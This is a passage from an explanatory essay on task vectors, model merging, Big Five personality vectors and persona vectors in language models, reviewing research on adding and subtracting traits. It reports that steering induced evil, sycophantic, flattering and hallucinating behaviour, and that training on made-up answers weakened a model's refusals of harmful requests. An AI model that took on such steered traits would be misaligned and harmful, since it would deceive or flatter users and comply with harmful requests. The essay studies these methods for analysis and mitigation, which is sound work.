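Suppose the tasks are reading digits and classifying satellite photographs. The combined model must treat digits exactly as the digit specialist would, satellite photographs as the satellite specialist would, and a picture of a dog as the base model would. The disentanglement error measures how far a real model departs from this by adding its rates of disagreement with the specialists. If it differs from the digit specialist on 3 per cent of digits and from the satellite specialist on 5 per cent of satellite photographs, the error is 0.08. In CLIP the error was small near the base model and grew once the scaling factors exceeded 1, which helps to explain why small factors work best.

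Fine-tuning makes small changes, and any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, but near-linearity can't fully explain disentanglement. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced the smallest CLIP model with its linear approximation around the base and added the same eight vectors. Average accuracy was 57.1 per cent, compared with 71.4 per cent for the real network. Linearity did help when they fine-tuned the approximation from the start, and adding the resulting vectors gave 76.5 per cent.

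They also found that a shared base is not enough for specialists to combine well. They started eight specialists from one set of random weights, with no pre-training. The specialists averaged 48.5 per cent on their own tasks, but the model with all eight vectors added scored 5.5 per cent, barely more than the untrained network's 5.3 per cent. So disentanglement develops during pre-training, and sibling models combine well both because their weights line up and because of what their common ancestor had already learned.

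Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues didn't explain what produces disentanglement. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* offers a proof that a single property of the model is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes weight vectors orthogonal. If that is right, orthogonality is a sign of disentanglement, not its cause. In *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) attribute interference to fine-tuning that changes weights other tasks depend on, so they train only the weights to which the model's output is least sensitive. These turn out to be mostly the same weights regardless of which task is used to find them, and the resulting vectors can be added and subtracted with less interference.

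The definition assumes that each task has its own inputs. That is reasonable for digits and satellite photographs, but a trait such as agreeableness can show in a reply to almost any message. Two traits therefore have no separate sets of inputs on which each could act alone, so the success of these experiments gives little reason to expect traits to add as cleanly as skills.

### What a proof can guarantee

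Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* that adding a second task vector produces a model that is good at both tasks if the tasks are unrelated or aligned. They also prove that subtracting the vector removes the second task while preserving the first if the tasks are unrelated or contradictory. The required scaling factor depends on the correlation between the tasks. For adding, it is a little more than one minus the correlation, so closely aligned tasks need very little of the second vector.

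The proof covers a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with one layer and one attention head, far smaller than any model in use. Every task is a yes-or-no question, and the answer depends on which of two opposing kinds of token is more common in the input, much like classifying a review by counting positive and negative words. Li and colleagues also tried subtraction on Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, and report that the results agreed with the theory, though the proof doesn't cover that model.

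In an experiment with coloured digits, both tasks are to say whether a digit is odd or even. In aligned tasks, odd digits tend to be red and even ones green in both sets of pictures. In contradictory tasks, the second set reverses the colours, and in unrelated tasks, colour is informative in only one set. Li and colleagues added the first task vector in full and then looked for the best factor λ for the second.

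| Relation between tasks | Aim | Best λ | Accuracy on task 1 (%) | Accuracy on task 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Keep both | 1.4 | 91.8 | 88.4 |
| Unrelated | Forget task 2 | −0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Aligned | Keep both | 0.2 | 95.6 | 92.5 |
| Aligned | Forget task 2 | 0.0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Contradictory | Keep both | 0.6 | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| Contradictory | Forget task 2 | −1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

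With aligned tasks, no subtraction could remove the second task without harming the first. With contradictory tasks, adding the second vector harmed performance on both. The two successful cases of forgetting also differ, although the word can refer to either in this literature. In one, the model scored 50.3 per cent on a yes-or-no question, about what one would expect from guessing after losing the skill. In the other, it scored 5.0 per cent, so it was almost always wrong, presumably because it still went by colour and the colours were now misleading.

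### Grafting a few thousand weights

A task vector changes nearly every weight a little, but much of this change may be unnecessary. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 13 tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. For each task they looked for a small set of weights to copy from the fine-tuned model into the pre-trained one, a method they call model grafting. Copying fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01 per cent of the total, recovered over 95 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance on average. On one standard test of film reviews, the grafted model scored 92.4 per cent and the fine-tuned one 92.3.

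The grafted models' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. On single-sentence tasks, the average gap between the two shrank from 7.5 to 2.5 percentage points, so leaving out most of the fine-tuning changes had reduced an unwanted side effect. When one model had learned several tasks, the sets of weights for different tasks barely overlapped unless the tasks were similar.

This looks more like a transplant than anything in Ilharco and colleagues' experiments, since a small, identifiable set of weights does a specific job in the recipient. But the recipient's new skill still depended indirectly on examples of the task, because Panigrahi and colleagues used them to find the right weights. Choosing the weights that had changed most worked much worse. The small sets existed after training with a plain form of gradient descent, whereas with AdamW, a more common method, they existed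 only when an extra penalty discouraged weights from changing.

A few thousand numbers can't contain an understanding of English film reviews, so the pre-trained model must already have nearly everything the skill requires. The graft presumably supplies a way of applying that knowledge to the task. The donor's contribution can therefore be necessary for the ability even if it makes up very little of it.

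### Moving the ability to reason

Since 2022, researchers have applied subtraction to untruthfulness, social bias and invented facts, according to *Task Vector Bases*, and have developed many ways to reduce conflicts when adding. They have also tried to transfer broader abilities. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, took two public versions of the model Qwen2.5, both trained on the same school mathematics problems. One had learned by imitating worked solutions. The other had undergone reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own solutions and training favours those that earn a higher reward. They subtracted the first from the second:

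reasoning vector = reinforcement-trained weights − imitation-trained weights

The subtraction should cancel what both models had learned from the problems themselves and leave what reinforcement learning had added. Zbeeb and colleagues then added the vector at full strength to two sizes of the ordinary instruction-following Qwen2.5 and tested the results with and without the instruction "Think step by step".

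| Test and model size | Recipient | With vector | With vector and instruction | Reinforcement-trained donor with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 1.5B | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 46.8 |
| School mathematics, 7B | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 | 57.3 |
| Writing code, 1.5B | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 51.8 |
| Writing code, 7B | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| Science questions, 1.5B | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 25.8 |
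| Science questions, 7B | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 | 37.0 |
| Mixed hard reasoning, 1.5B | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| Mixed hard reasoning, 7B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 28.2 |

Subtracting the vector from the smaller recipient lowered its mathematics score to 33.4 per cent. The gains from adding it are mostly two to four points and come from single runs, so they are tentative. The one large gain was on mixed hard reasoning, where the smaller recipient's original score was so low that it may have been failing to give its answers in the expected form. The vector alone also made the larger model slightly worse at science questions.

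The code results are the most informative about what the vector transferred. The donor was worse at code than the recipient, yet its vector improved the recipient's code, so the recipient can't have inherited superior programming skill. It may have received a general habit of working through problems, which it combined with its own knowledge of programming. Or the vector may have made it more likely to use abilities it already had.

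The instruction "Think step by step" accounts for almost half of the smaller model's gain in mathematics, and Zbeeb and colleagues conclude that it activates the transferred ability. If so, the recipient does not fully use its new ability without the instruction. But they don't compare this with the unchanged recipient given the same instruction, which might have improved just as much.

### A skill without learning

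None of these recipients practised anything, so whether they have a skill in Ryle's sense depends on whether they can handle unfamiliar cases, correct themselves and keep improving. There is some evidence that they can handle unfamiliar cases. Zbeeb and colleagues rewrote the mathematics problems with larger numbers and more steps, with irrelevant digits and typing errors, or with the sentences in a different order. The vector alone still raised the smaller model's scores by 2.6 to 3.7 points, which memorised solutions would not explain.

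Ilharco and colleagues used the analogy formula to help CLIP recognise objects in sketches or photographs when it had no training examples of the object in that form. In the smallest version of CLIP, this raised average accuracy from 79.3 to 83.2 per cent. After training on four examples of each object, the model reached 84.9 per cent with the graft and 84.7 per cent without it. The graft didn't prevent further learning, but a few examples alone worked almost as well as the graft and the examples together.

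These experiments score only final answers, so they do not test self-correction. The comparison with learning therefore describes the recipients' abilities more accurately than it describes how they acquired them. It also does not establish how much of those abilities came from the donor.

### What subtracting toxicity removes

The toxicity experiment is harder to describe as the removal of a skill. A skill at writing insults would show when someone asked for one, but Ilharco and colleagues measured how often the model produced toxic text when nobody had asked for it. They also tried prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, and the edited model still gave such replies often enough to leave considerable room for improvement. This suggests that the edit made the model less likely to produce toxic text but left it able to do so.

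A lower rate of doing something unprompted is closer to losing a habit. The comparison is loose, because Ryle's habits repeat the same performance and toxic comments vary a good deal. GPT-2 was also not very toxic before the subtraction, and the same method might not remove a stronger habit. Ilharco and colleagues found with CLIP that subtraction worked less well when fine-tuning had improved the model only slightly, and they warn that behaviour a model already shows strongly is harder to remove this way.

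We would need evidence of a wider pattern to call it a trait. A person who becomes less hostile usually also becomes more patient and interprets other people's remarks more generously. We can't tell from perplexity and a toxicity classifier whether anything similar happened to GPT-2. The toxic comments used to train the donor are also short, informal and often about politics, so the subtraction removes some of those qualities too. One could isolate the hostility better by fine-tuning a second donor on polite comments from the same source and subtracting only the difference between the two donors, much as Zbeeb and colleagues did for reasoning.

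## Adding Big Five personality traits to a model that plays Beethoven

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, went beyond toxicity and tried to move traits that psychologists already recognise. They used the Big Five, which rates people on openness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low).

### Ten donors from one assistant

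All the donors in the main experiments came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with about eight billion weights. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of it, one for the high end and one for the low end of each trait. Each copy trained for about forty minutes on 10,000 example dialogues. The researchers then subtracted the original model's weights from each donor's to get ten personality vectors. Llama's developer had already trained this shared base beyond pre-training to act as an assistant, so it had a style of its own before the fine-tuning.

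The researchers measured the traits by turning the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire, into an interview. The model answered each question in its own words, and another language model, GPT-4o, scored the answers from 1 (the trait is absent) to 5 (it is strong). Ten people also scored a sample of 400 answers, and their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.92. So GPT-4o scores the answers much as people do, but this doesn't show whether the answers predict what the model does in other situations. The interview also partly measures role-play, because it began by asking the model to imagine that it was a real person.

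As a second measure, Sun and colleagues had each model introduce itself in 300 words and counted the kinds of words that earlier research had linked to each trait.

### One trait at different strengths

Sun and colleagues first added each vector to the original assistant at twenty strengths, from 0.1 to 2.0. The correlation between strength and the score for the intended trait was above 0.9. Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, whereas a competing method that adjusts individual neurons while the model runs moved it only between 3.0 and 4.2. Strengths above 1 exaggerated the trait beyond anything in the donor. With the low-agreeableness vector at strength 1, the model wrote that it was interested only in people who could help it. At strength 2, it wrote "you're just a pawn in my game". Average performance on an instruction-following test stayed about the same at every strength.

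The wide range for agreeableness comes from two donors. The assistant's score started at 4.24, and the low vector lowered it while the high vector raised it. The recipient was the base model itself, with no fine-tuning to preserve, so at strength 1 the result is an exact copy of the donor. This experiment shows that researchers can set the strength of a trait quite finely, but a test of inheritance needs a recipient that already has a character.

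### Making Beethoven outgoing

For that, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the same assistant to play historical and fictional characters. The model that played Beethoven scored 2.4 for extraversion. They combined it with the high-extraversion vector as follows:

new weights = base + 0.6 · Beethoven vector + 1.4 · extraversion vector

The score rose to 3.9. The original Beethoven model had agreed that it was sometimes shy or inhibited, and described feeling isolated from other children. The modified model answered the same question with "Shy? Me? I am not shy", and called itself a master of its craft and a genius.

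This graft discards 40 per cent of the change that turned the base model into Beethoven. Its weights are 0.6 times those of the Beethoven model, plus 1.4 times those of the extravert model, minus those of the base model. Weakening the Beethoven vector could have changed the score by itself, because it moves the model back towards the assistant, which scored 2.80. But that could explain only a few tenths of a point, so most of the rise must come from the extraversion vector.

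The rise was still smaller than simple addition would predict. The extravert donor scored 4.48, which is 1.68 above the base, and Beethoven scored 0.4 below it. If scores added up as weights do, the new model would have reached

2.80 + 0.6 · (−0.4) + 1.4 · 1.68 ≈ 4.9

Some of the shortfall may come from the scale, which stops at 5 and leaves little room for high scores to rise. Beethoven's reserve may also have persisted more than its coefficient suggests. Parfit expected something like this in fusion, where the stronger of two opposed features survives in a weaker form.

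The answers show more than the scores about how the two sources combined. When Sun and colleagues added a low-conscientiousness vector to a model playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, he announced that plans are for the weak and that he acts instead, without becoming muddled or forgetful. With low openness added, Newton denied having an active imagination, saying he was a man of reason and logic. In both cases the new trait appears as something that character might believe about himself, which is closer to partial merging than to a transplanted organ doing its own fixed job.

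The outgoing version may also have lost some of Beethoven's character. When asked if he was sociable, the original Beethoven talked about composing and his passion for music. The outgoing version called himself a "social butterfly" and didn't mention music. This is only one answer, and Sun and colleagues' tables list scores only for the trait each vector was meant to change, so they don't show whether other traits changed too.

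There is reason to expect that the ten personality donors also changed in traits that were not targeted. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) pushed three models towards each of 24 traits, using prompts in some runs and training in others, and then measured all the traits. Untargeted traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the targeted one. If the same happened in the donors, their vectors also contain those changes.

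### Korean, Chinese and photographs

Sun and colleagues made the same kind of graft into Korean and Chinese versions of Llama, although the dialogues used to train the donor models were in English. Eighteen of the twenty scores moved in the intended direction. For example, the high-extraversion graft raised the Korean model's extraversion score from 3.15 to 4.44 and the Chinese model's from 2.25 to 3.75. Several other changes were small, such as the drop in the Chinese model's openness score from 3.32 to 3.20 after the low-openness graft.

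The two failures were sizable. The vector for high conscientiousness lowered the Korean model's score from 4.00 to 3.38, and the one for low neuroticism raised the Chinese model's from 1.43 to 2.00. The coefficients may partly explain the second failure. If Sun and colleagues again kept only 0.6 of the recipient's own fine-tuning, that alone would have moved the Chinese model's score back towards the base model's 2.57. This doesn't explain the Korean model's drop.

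They also applied the vectors to a model that can discuss pictures. They changed only the part that handles language and left the part that processes images alone, so any difference would be in how the model talked about what it saw. They showed it photographs liked by people with a strong form of each trait and asked how the scene made it feel. Ten human judges compared the replies of the high-trait and low-trait versions, and the models tended to respond more favourably to pictures that matched their traits.

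These results rule out the possibility that the vectors contain only a collection of English phrases. They are much weaker evidence that the vectors would work in less closely related models, because every recipient was a Llama 3.1 model of the same size and had the same ancestor as the donors. Sun and colleagues trained a separate set of donors for Qwen2.5, the other model in the study.

### Five traits at once

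A personality has a level on every trait, so Sun and colleagues also added five vectors together, one per trait. There are 32 combinations of high and low. The models followed instructions less well once the five strengths summed to more than 2, so the researchers used strengths from 0.1 to 0.4 for each vector, which made 128 models. They then correlated each trait's score with its intended strength. For comparison, they described the desired person in the prompt, using phrases such as "very outgoing" or "a bit outgoing".

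| Method | Llama, interview | Llama, word counts | Qwen, interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Adjusting individual neurons | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Adding the vectors | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Adding with DARE | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| TIES-Merging | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| TIES-Merging with DARE | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

The fall from above 0.9 to 0.58 may overstate the interference. Strengths up to 0.4 produce smaller differences between models than strengths up to 2.0, so the same amount of noise lowers the correlation more. But the prompt did much better than the vectors in the interview, so the traits can be combined. In the self-introductions, where all the correlations are low, the best way of adding the vectors did about as well as the prompt.

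TIES-Merging and DARE are two methods for reducing conflict between task vectors. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) designed the first, in *TIES-Merging*, to deal with two problems in averaging. An important change to a weight gets diluted by other vectors that barely changed it, and changes in opposite directions cancel. The method has three steps:

1. Trim: in each vector, keep the largest changes and set the rest to zero. In their tests, keeping the top 20 per cent left performance about the same.
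2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Merge: average only the changes that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros.

Suppose four vectors change one weight by +0.4, +0.2, −0.3 and +0.01, and the last is small enough to trim. The other three sum to +0.3, so the elected sign is positive, and the merged change is the average of +0.4 and +0.2, which is +0.3. A plain average of all four would be about +0.08. Parfit's opposed features weaken each other, whereas TIES discards the changes on the side with the smaller total, separately for each weight.

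It didn't help with personalities when used on its own, and it did considerable harm with Qwen. This may be because a vote favours what most of the vectors have in common and overrules a change that only one trait needs.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced DARE, short for "drop and rescale", in *Language Models are Super Mario*. It deletes each change in a task vector at random with probability p, then divides the surviving ones by 1 − p. At p = 0.5, the rate Sun and colleagues used, a change of 0.002 becomes either 0 or 0.004. The average is still

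0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.004 = 0.002

Each number a layer produces is a sum of many such contributions, so the random errors partly cancel out. Yu and colleagues could often delete 90 per cent of the changes, and sometimes 99 per cent, with little loss of ability.

Sun and colleagues attribute the interference to the angles between their personality vectors, which all had cosines above 0.3 with one another. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In their explanation, DARE helps by reducing this overlap. But the average outcome of DARE is the original vector, so it can't remove what the vectors share. At p = 0.5 it lowers a cosine of 0.3 to about 0.15, but only because the random gaps make each vector longer in directions of its own. At that setting, two vectors also both change a given weight only a quarter of the time, which might be what matters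 in a nonlinear network.

The angle between two task vectors may not reliably predict how much they interfere. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) added pairs of task vectors and measured how far the model's predictions departed from the sum of the two separate effects. On programming prompts, a code vector interfered with a safety vector about six percentage points more than with a mathematics vector. On mathematics prompts there was no difference. In a further test on public programming prompts, the gap was 6.9 points for plain prompts but 0.3 when the same prompts used the training layout. A personality graft that shows little interference in one style of interview could therefore show more in another kind of conversation.

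### What subtraction takes away

Sun and colleagues' scores don't support their claim that subtracting a vector for low extraversion made the model more outgoing. Subtracting the vector should have that effect if adding it makes a model more reserved.

| Trait | Base | High donor | Low donor | Base minus high vector | Base minus low vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
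| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Every score in the last column is below the base. Subtracting a low vector left the trait higher than subtracting the high one, so the vectors contain some information about direction, but both subtractions lowered the score.

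A short derivation suggests why. Write the two vectors for a trait as

high = c + t

low = c − t

where c is what they share and t is what separates them. If the vectors have equal length, c and t are at right angles, and the cosine between high and low is

cos = (|c|² − |t|²) / (|c|² + |t|²)

Let s be the share of each vector's squared length that lies in c. Then cos = 2s − 1, so s = (1 + cos) / 2. A cosine of 0.3 gives s = 0.65. Nearly two thirds of the squared length of the "low extraversion" vector would then be something the "high extraversion" vector contains as well. Subtracting it gives

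base − low = base − c + t

which adds the wanted t but also removes c.

This doesn't fully explain the table. If scores changed in proportion to changes in the weights, a vector that lowered extraversion when added would have to raise it when subtracted, whatever else it contained. So removing c must affect the scores more than adding it does, and the averages over the five traits are consistent with this. The two additions lowered the score by only 0.2 on average, with some traits rising and others falling. The two subtractions lowered every trait, by an average of 1.0, and which vector was subtracted shifted the score by only about 0.45 either side of that average.

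All ten donors were trained on dialogue in the voice of a person with feelings and opinions, so c probably contains that way of speaking. This would explain the lopsidedness. The assistant could already speak that way when the interview called for it, so adding more of c made little difference. After c was subtracted, the answers included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". Such answers give a scorer little sign of any trait, which would lower all five scores, including neuroticism. Sun and colleagues conclude that subtraction damages general conversational ability. But the disclaimers are fluent, so the damage may be narrower, mainly a loss of the model's readiness to talk as a human being.

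The derivation treats high and low as mirror images on either side of c, and they may not be. Hunter and colleagues compared the directions in which fine-tuning on their 24 traits moved a model's activations. All 276 cosines were positive, largely because of one shared axis. When they removed that axis, opposite traits still did not point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues' vectors are in the weights, not the activations, but the same could be true of them. Suppose that

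high = g + u

low = g + w

with g, u and w all at right angles and the two vectors equally long. A cosine of 0.3 now means that g has only 30 per cent of the squared length. The midpoint c still has 65 per cent, but more than half of that is just the average of two unrelated changes, u and w. On this version, "low extraversion" is a different way of talking, not extraversion in reverse, and removing it gives no reason to expect an extravert.

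### Cancelling the shared part

Both versions suggest the same remedy, which is to subtract one donor from its opposite:

high − low = (c + t) − (c − t) = 2t

Half of this difference is t. Adding t should strengthen the trait and subtracting it should weaken it, and the model keeps c either way. If the vectors are not exact opposites, the difference is u − w, and g still cancels. Zbeeb and colleagues used the same idea to isolate reasoning. The subtraction cancels only what the two donors have in common. If the outgoing dialogues were also longer than the reserved ones, the difference would contain a preference for length.

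Sun and colleagues had what they needed to try this, but they subtracted the vectors one at a time. A related method has worked for other unwanted behaviour. In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained one adapter on ordinary instructions and another (the "anti-expert") on untruthful answers to the same instructions. They reasoned that a model needs language and narrative skills even to make things up, so the anti-expert must contain useful skills. For each row of the adapters' weight matrices, they found the direction midway between the two adapters and subtracted only the part of the anti-expert's row at right angles to it. When the two rows have equal length, this is the same as the split into c and t above.

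Subtracting the whole anti-expert made the text repetitive once its weight exceeded 0.6. In one example, the model kept repeating that a tortoise is faster than a hare. Leaving the shared part in place avoided most of this damage, and the text stayed fluent at higher weights. Truthfulness improved only modestly. GPT-3.5 judged 31.3 per cent of the original model's answers true, compared with 32.3 per cent after the best plain subtraction and 34.6 per cent after the best selective one.

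### Whether the assistant already had these characters

Sun and colleagues compared the donors with the original assistant by computing the cosine between their activations at each layer. On the interview questions, the activations diverged in the deeper layers. But when the assistant's prompt told it to have the relevant personality, the cosines stayed above 0.90 in every layer. They conclude that the assistant already represented the Big Five traits and that a personality vector evokes them, and they suspect that the vectors don't contain personalities themselves.

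A cosine of 0.90 is weaker evidence than it seems. By the formula above, two activations can share 95 per cent of their squared length, point in opposite directions in the remaining 5 per cent, and still have a cosine of 0.90. Models with nearly the same weights will have similar activations when they answer the same question, whatever their personalities. A more informative test would compare the extravert donor with an assistant told to be an introvert. If that cosine were also above 0.90, the measure could not distinguish the traits. The same problem affects their finding that donors and assistant look alike on mathematics problems, which they take as a sign that reasoning is undisturbed.

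The prompting results support evocation better. A few adjectives in the prompt made the unchanged assistant display all five traits at the intended strengths, more accurately than the vectors did. So it must have had those dispositions, or at least the ability to act them out, before any graft. Yu and colleagues similarly infer that fine-tuning in general mainly unlocks abilities from pre-training. They found that deleting even a tenth of a model's finished weights ruined it, while deleting most of the changes from fine-tuning did not. This shows that the changes are highly redundant, but a new ability could also be stored redundantly.

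The extraversion vector could still carry other habits from its donor, such as favourite phrases or topics from the 10,000 dialogues. Sun and colleagues didn't look for such habits in the outgoing Beethoven, and an extraversion score can't reveal them.

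## Persona vectors and whether there is a donor at all

Sun and colleagues trained a separate donor for each trait, but a persona vector usually involves no second model. Researchers compute it from the activations of the model they intend to change, so it is unclear whether the recipient inherits anything.

### From a description to a direction

The method comes from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which announced experiments on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It starts with the name of a trait and a description in ordinary language. For evil, the description might be a wish to harm and manipulate people. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, give the steps that follow:

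1. Prompt the model to take on the trait, and have it answer questions that give the trait a chance to show.
2. Prompt it to take on the opposite, and collect answers in the same way.
3. Use another language model to discard answers that don't show the intended behaviour.
4. At each layer, average the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for the two sets.
5. Subtract the second average from the first.

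persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

If the two averages at some layer were (3, 1, 4) and (1, 2, 4), the vector would be (2, −1, 0). The third number cancels because it is the same in both sets, and the topics of the questions should mostly cancel in the same way. Any other consistent difference between the two sets, such as length, remains in the vector.

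Researchers test whether the vector affects behaviour by adding it while the model runs. When steered with the evil vector, Anthropic's models began to talk about unethical acts; with the sycophancy vector, they began to flatter the user; and with the hallucination vector, they began to make up information. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that subtracting the sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three unmodified assistants brought both traits below 6 per cent. The answers stayed coherent in every case but one, where coherence fell to 40 per cent.

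Subtracting a persona vector does more damage when the model acquired the trait in training. Anthropic fine-tuned models on flawed data that gave them unwanted traits, then steered against those traits. This weakened the traits but also made the models less capable. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, measured the loss in a model that was learning new facts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 events from after its training data ended, which raised its accuracy on them from about 6 to 93 per cent but also made it more likely to hallucinate. When they subtracted enough of the hallucination vector to undo that increase in hallucination, accuracy on the new facts fell to 37 per cent. They explain the drop by a similarity between new facts and hallucinations, since both are statements the model would not previously have made. On this account, the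 hallucination vector is also partly a vector for stating new facts.

### Supplying the trait so that training doesn't

Preventive steering avoids much of this damage by adding the unwanted direction during training and removing it afterwards. Anthropic compares it loosely to a vaccine. In Chen and Arditi's experiment, the model made things up no more often than before training, its accuracy on the new facts stayed at 79 per cent, and its score on a standard test of general knowledge did not fall.

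Suppose fitting the training examples requires an activation of 5 along the evil direction, and the model's own activation is 1. Ordinary training would change the weights until they supplied the missing 4. If researchers add the 4 themselves, the model already fits the examples, so training doesn't change the weights along that direction. When the researchers stop adding it, the activation returns to 1. If they add 6 instead, the total is 7, and training lowers the model's own activation to −1 to bring the total back to 5.

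Grant and colleagues found signs of this overshoot. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on evil answers and scored the resulting model for evil from 0 to 100. It scored 91.7 without steering and 33.3 when trained with the evil vector at strength 2. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection. With the evil vector in place, the training signal along the evil direction weakened the trait instead of strengthening it. After training, with the vector removed, the model's activations were further from evil than before training. The vector made the examples easier to predict only up to a strength of about 0.75. Beyond that, it supplied more evil than the model needed to fit the data, and the model's error rose again. Protection still kept improving, with a score of 2.8 at strength 9.

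This can't be the whole mechanism, because training can produce the trait by other routes. In another run, Grant and colleagues used no steering and deleted the part of the training signal that lay along the evil direction. The model still reached 89.6, compared with 90.0 normally.

Preventive steering also has side effects. When the evil answers were all in capital letters, the model learned to write 99.4 per cent in capitals without the steering and about half with it. Tang and colleagues found effects on safety that the usual test of general knowledge missed. After training on made-up answers with the hallucination vector added, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 4.4 per cent of a set of harmful requests, compared with 72.3 per cent without the vector, but it still hallucinated in 77.3 per cent of cases. Training on the made-up answers seems to have weakened the model's refusals, and the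 vector may largely have prevented this. With sycophancy, the effects on safety were small and varied between tests. These are single runs, but they suggest that the hallucination vector contains much besides hallucination.

### The same model under another prompt

If a persona vector is treated as a graft, its donor is the recipient model answering under different instructions. Inheritance requires a separate donor, and the only outside contribution here is the researchers' description of the trait, which determines what to look for. "Self-modification" is a closer term because the material is the model's own, but the model neither chooses the change nor carries it out.

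Ordinary steering may be most like a change of mood. A mood affects whatever someone is doing and then passes, and a steered model returns to normal when researchers stop adding the vector. But if they write the same vector into a bias, the model permanently gives exactly the same answers as it did under steering. Similarly, a bad mood that never lifted and showed in everything a person did would be hard to tell from a bad temper. The difference between a mood and a trait, in this case, is how long the researchers leave the vector in place.

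Preventive steering fits the comparison badly. The vector is present only during training, but it changes how the weights develop. Grant and colleagues' model, trained with an evil vector added, still became more evil than it had been before training, but far less evil than the same training would have made it without the vector.

### An early ancestor as donor

Donor and recipient can also be the same model at different stages of training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tried to extract vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 of the copies of OLMo-3-7B that its developers saved during pre-training and published. The earliest copy had been trained on 4.2 billion tokens of text and the latest on about 6 trillion.

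A model in pre-training continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave it a description of a character. One description presented Alex as a man bent on causing harm, and its opposite presented him as a natural helper. The model then continued a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". For each trait, the researchers kept only continuations that a judge model scored above 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence, and computed the vector from those.

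The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of pre-training, or roughly 13 billion tokens. At 21 billion tokens, the researchers asked how Alex would deal with business competitors. The unsteered model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. Humour developed much more slowly and was still weak at the end of pre-training. The directions may have existed earlier than these figures suggest, because the method works only once the model can portray a trait passably in writing.

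The added vectors were 0.3 to 0.5 times the typical length of an activation, and adding almost any vector that large might disturb a model. The researchers therefore also tested random vectors of the same length, and vectors computed after shuffling the evil and harmless labels on the texts. Neither control raised the traits much, and the real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect.

They then added vectors from the early copies to the finished assistant. The early vectors still brought out the traits, though later ones generally worked better. This is surprising because the earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, which means only about 9 per cent of an early vector's squared length lies along the later direction. That is still far more overlap than two unrelated directions would have in a space this large.

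So an early ancestor can act as a donor to its own descendant. But it doesn't supply anything the descendant lacks, because the finished assistant responds even better to directions from later in its own history. The early vector probably works because training refined the direction without replacing it.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint dates from 1.4 per cent of the way through pre-training. Most of the findings held, but evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant, so most of the model's earlier checkpoints were poor donors for that trait.

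A vector from an early copy of the model could still bring in a distinctive version of a trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil texts by motive and found that sadism, or harm for pleasure, became more common as pre-training went on. If an early vector made the finished assistant evil but rarely sadistic, the assistant would have taken on its ancestor's version of the trait. This remains open because the researchers sorted the texts they had extracted the vectors from, not the assistant's steered answers.

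A related experiment shows that a vector can carry a particular version of a trait. The researchers extracted three vectors for evil from OLMo-3, one each from descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. The vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another, and each could make the model more evil in the other two formats. But the vector from descriptions produced more characters who lash out when challenged, while the one from dialogues produced more who justify harm by their ideals, and very few sadists.

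### What post-training changes

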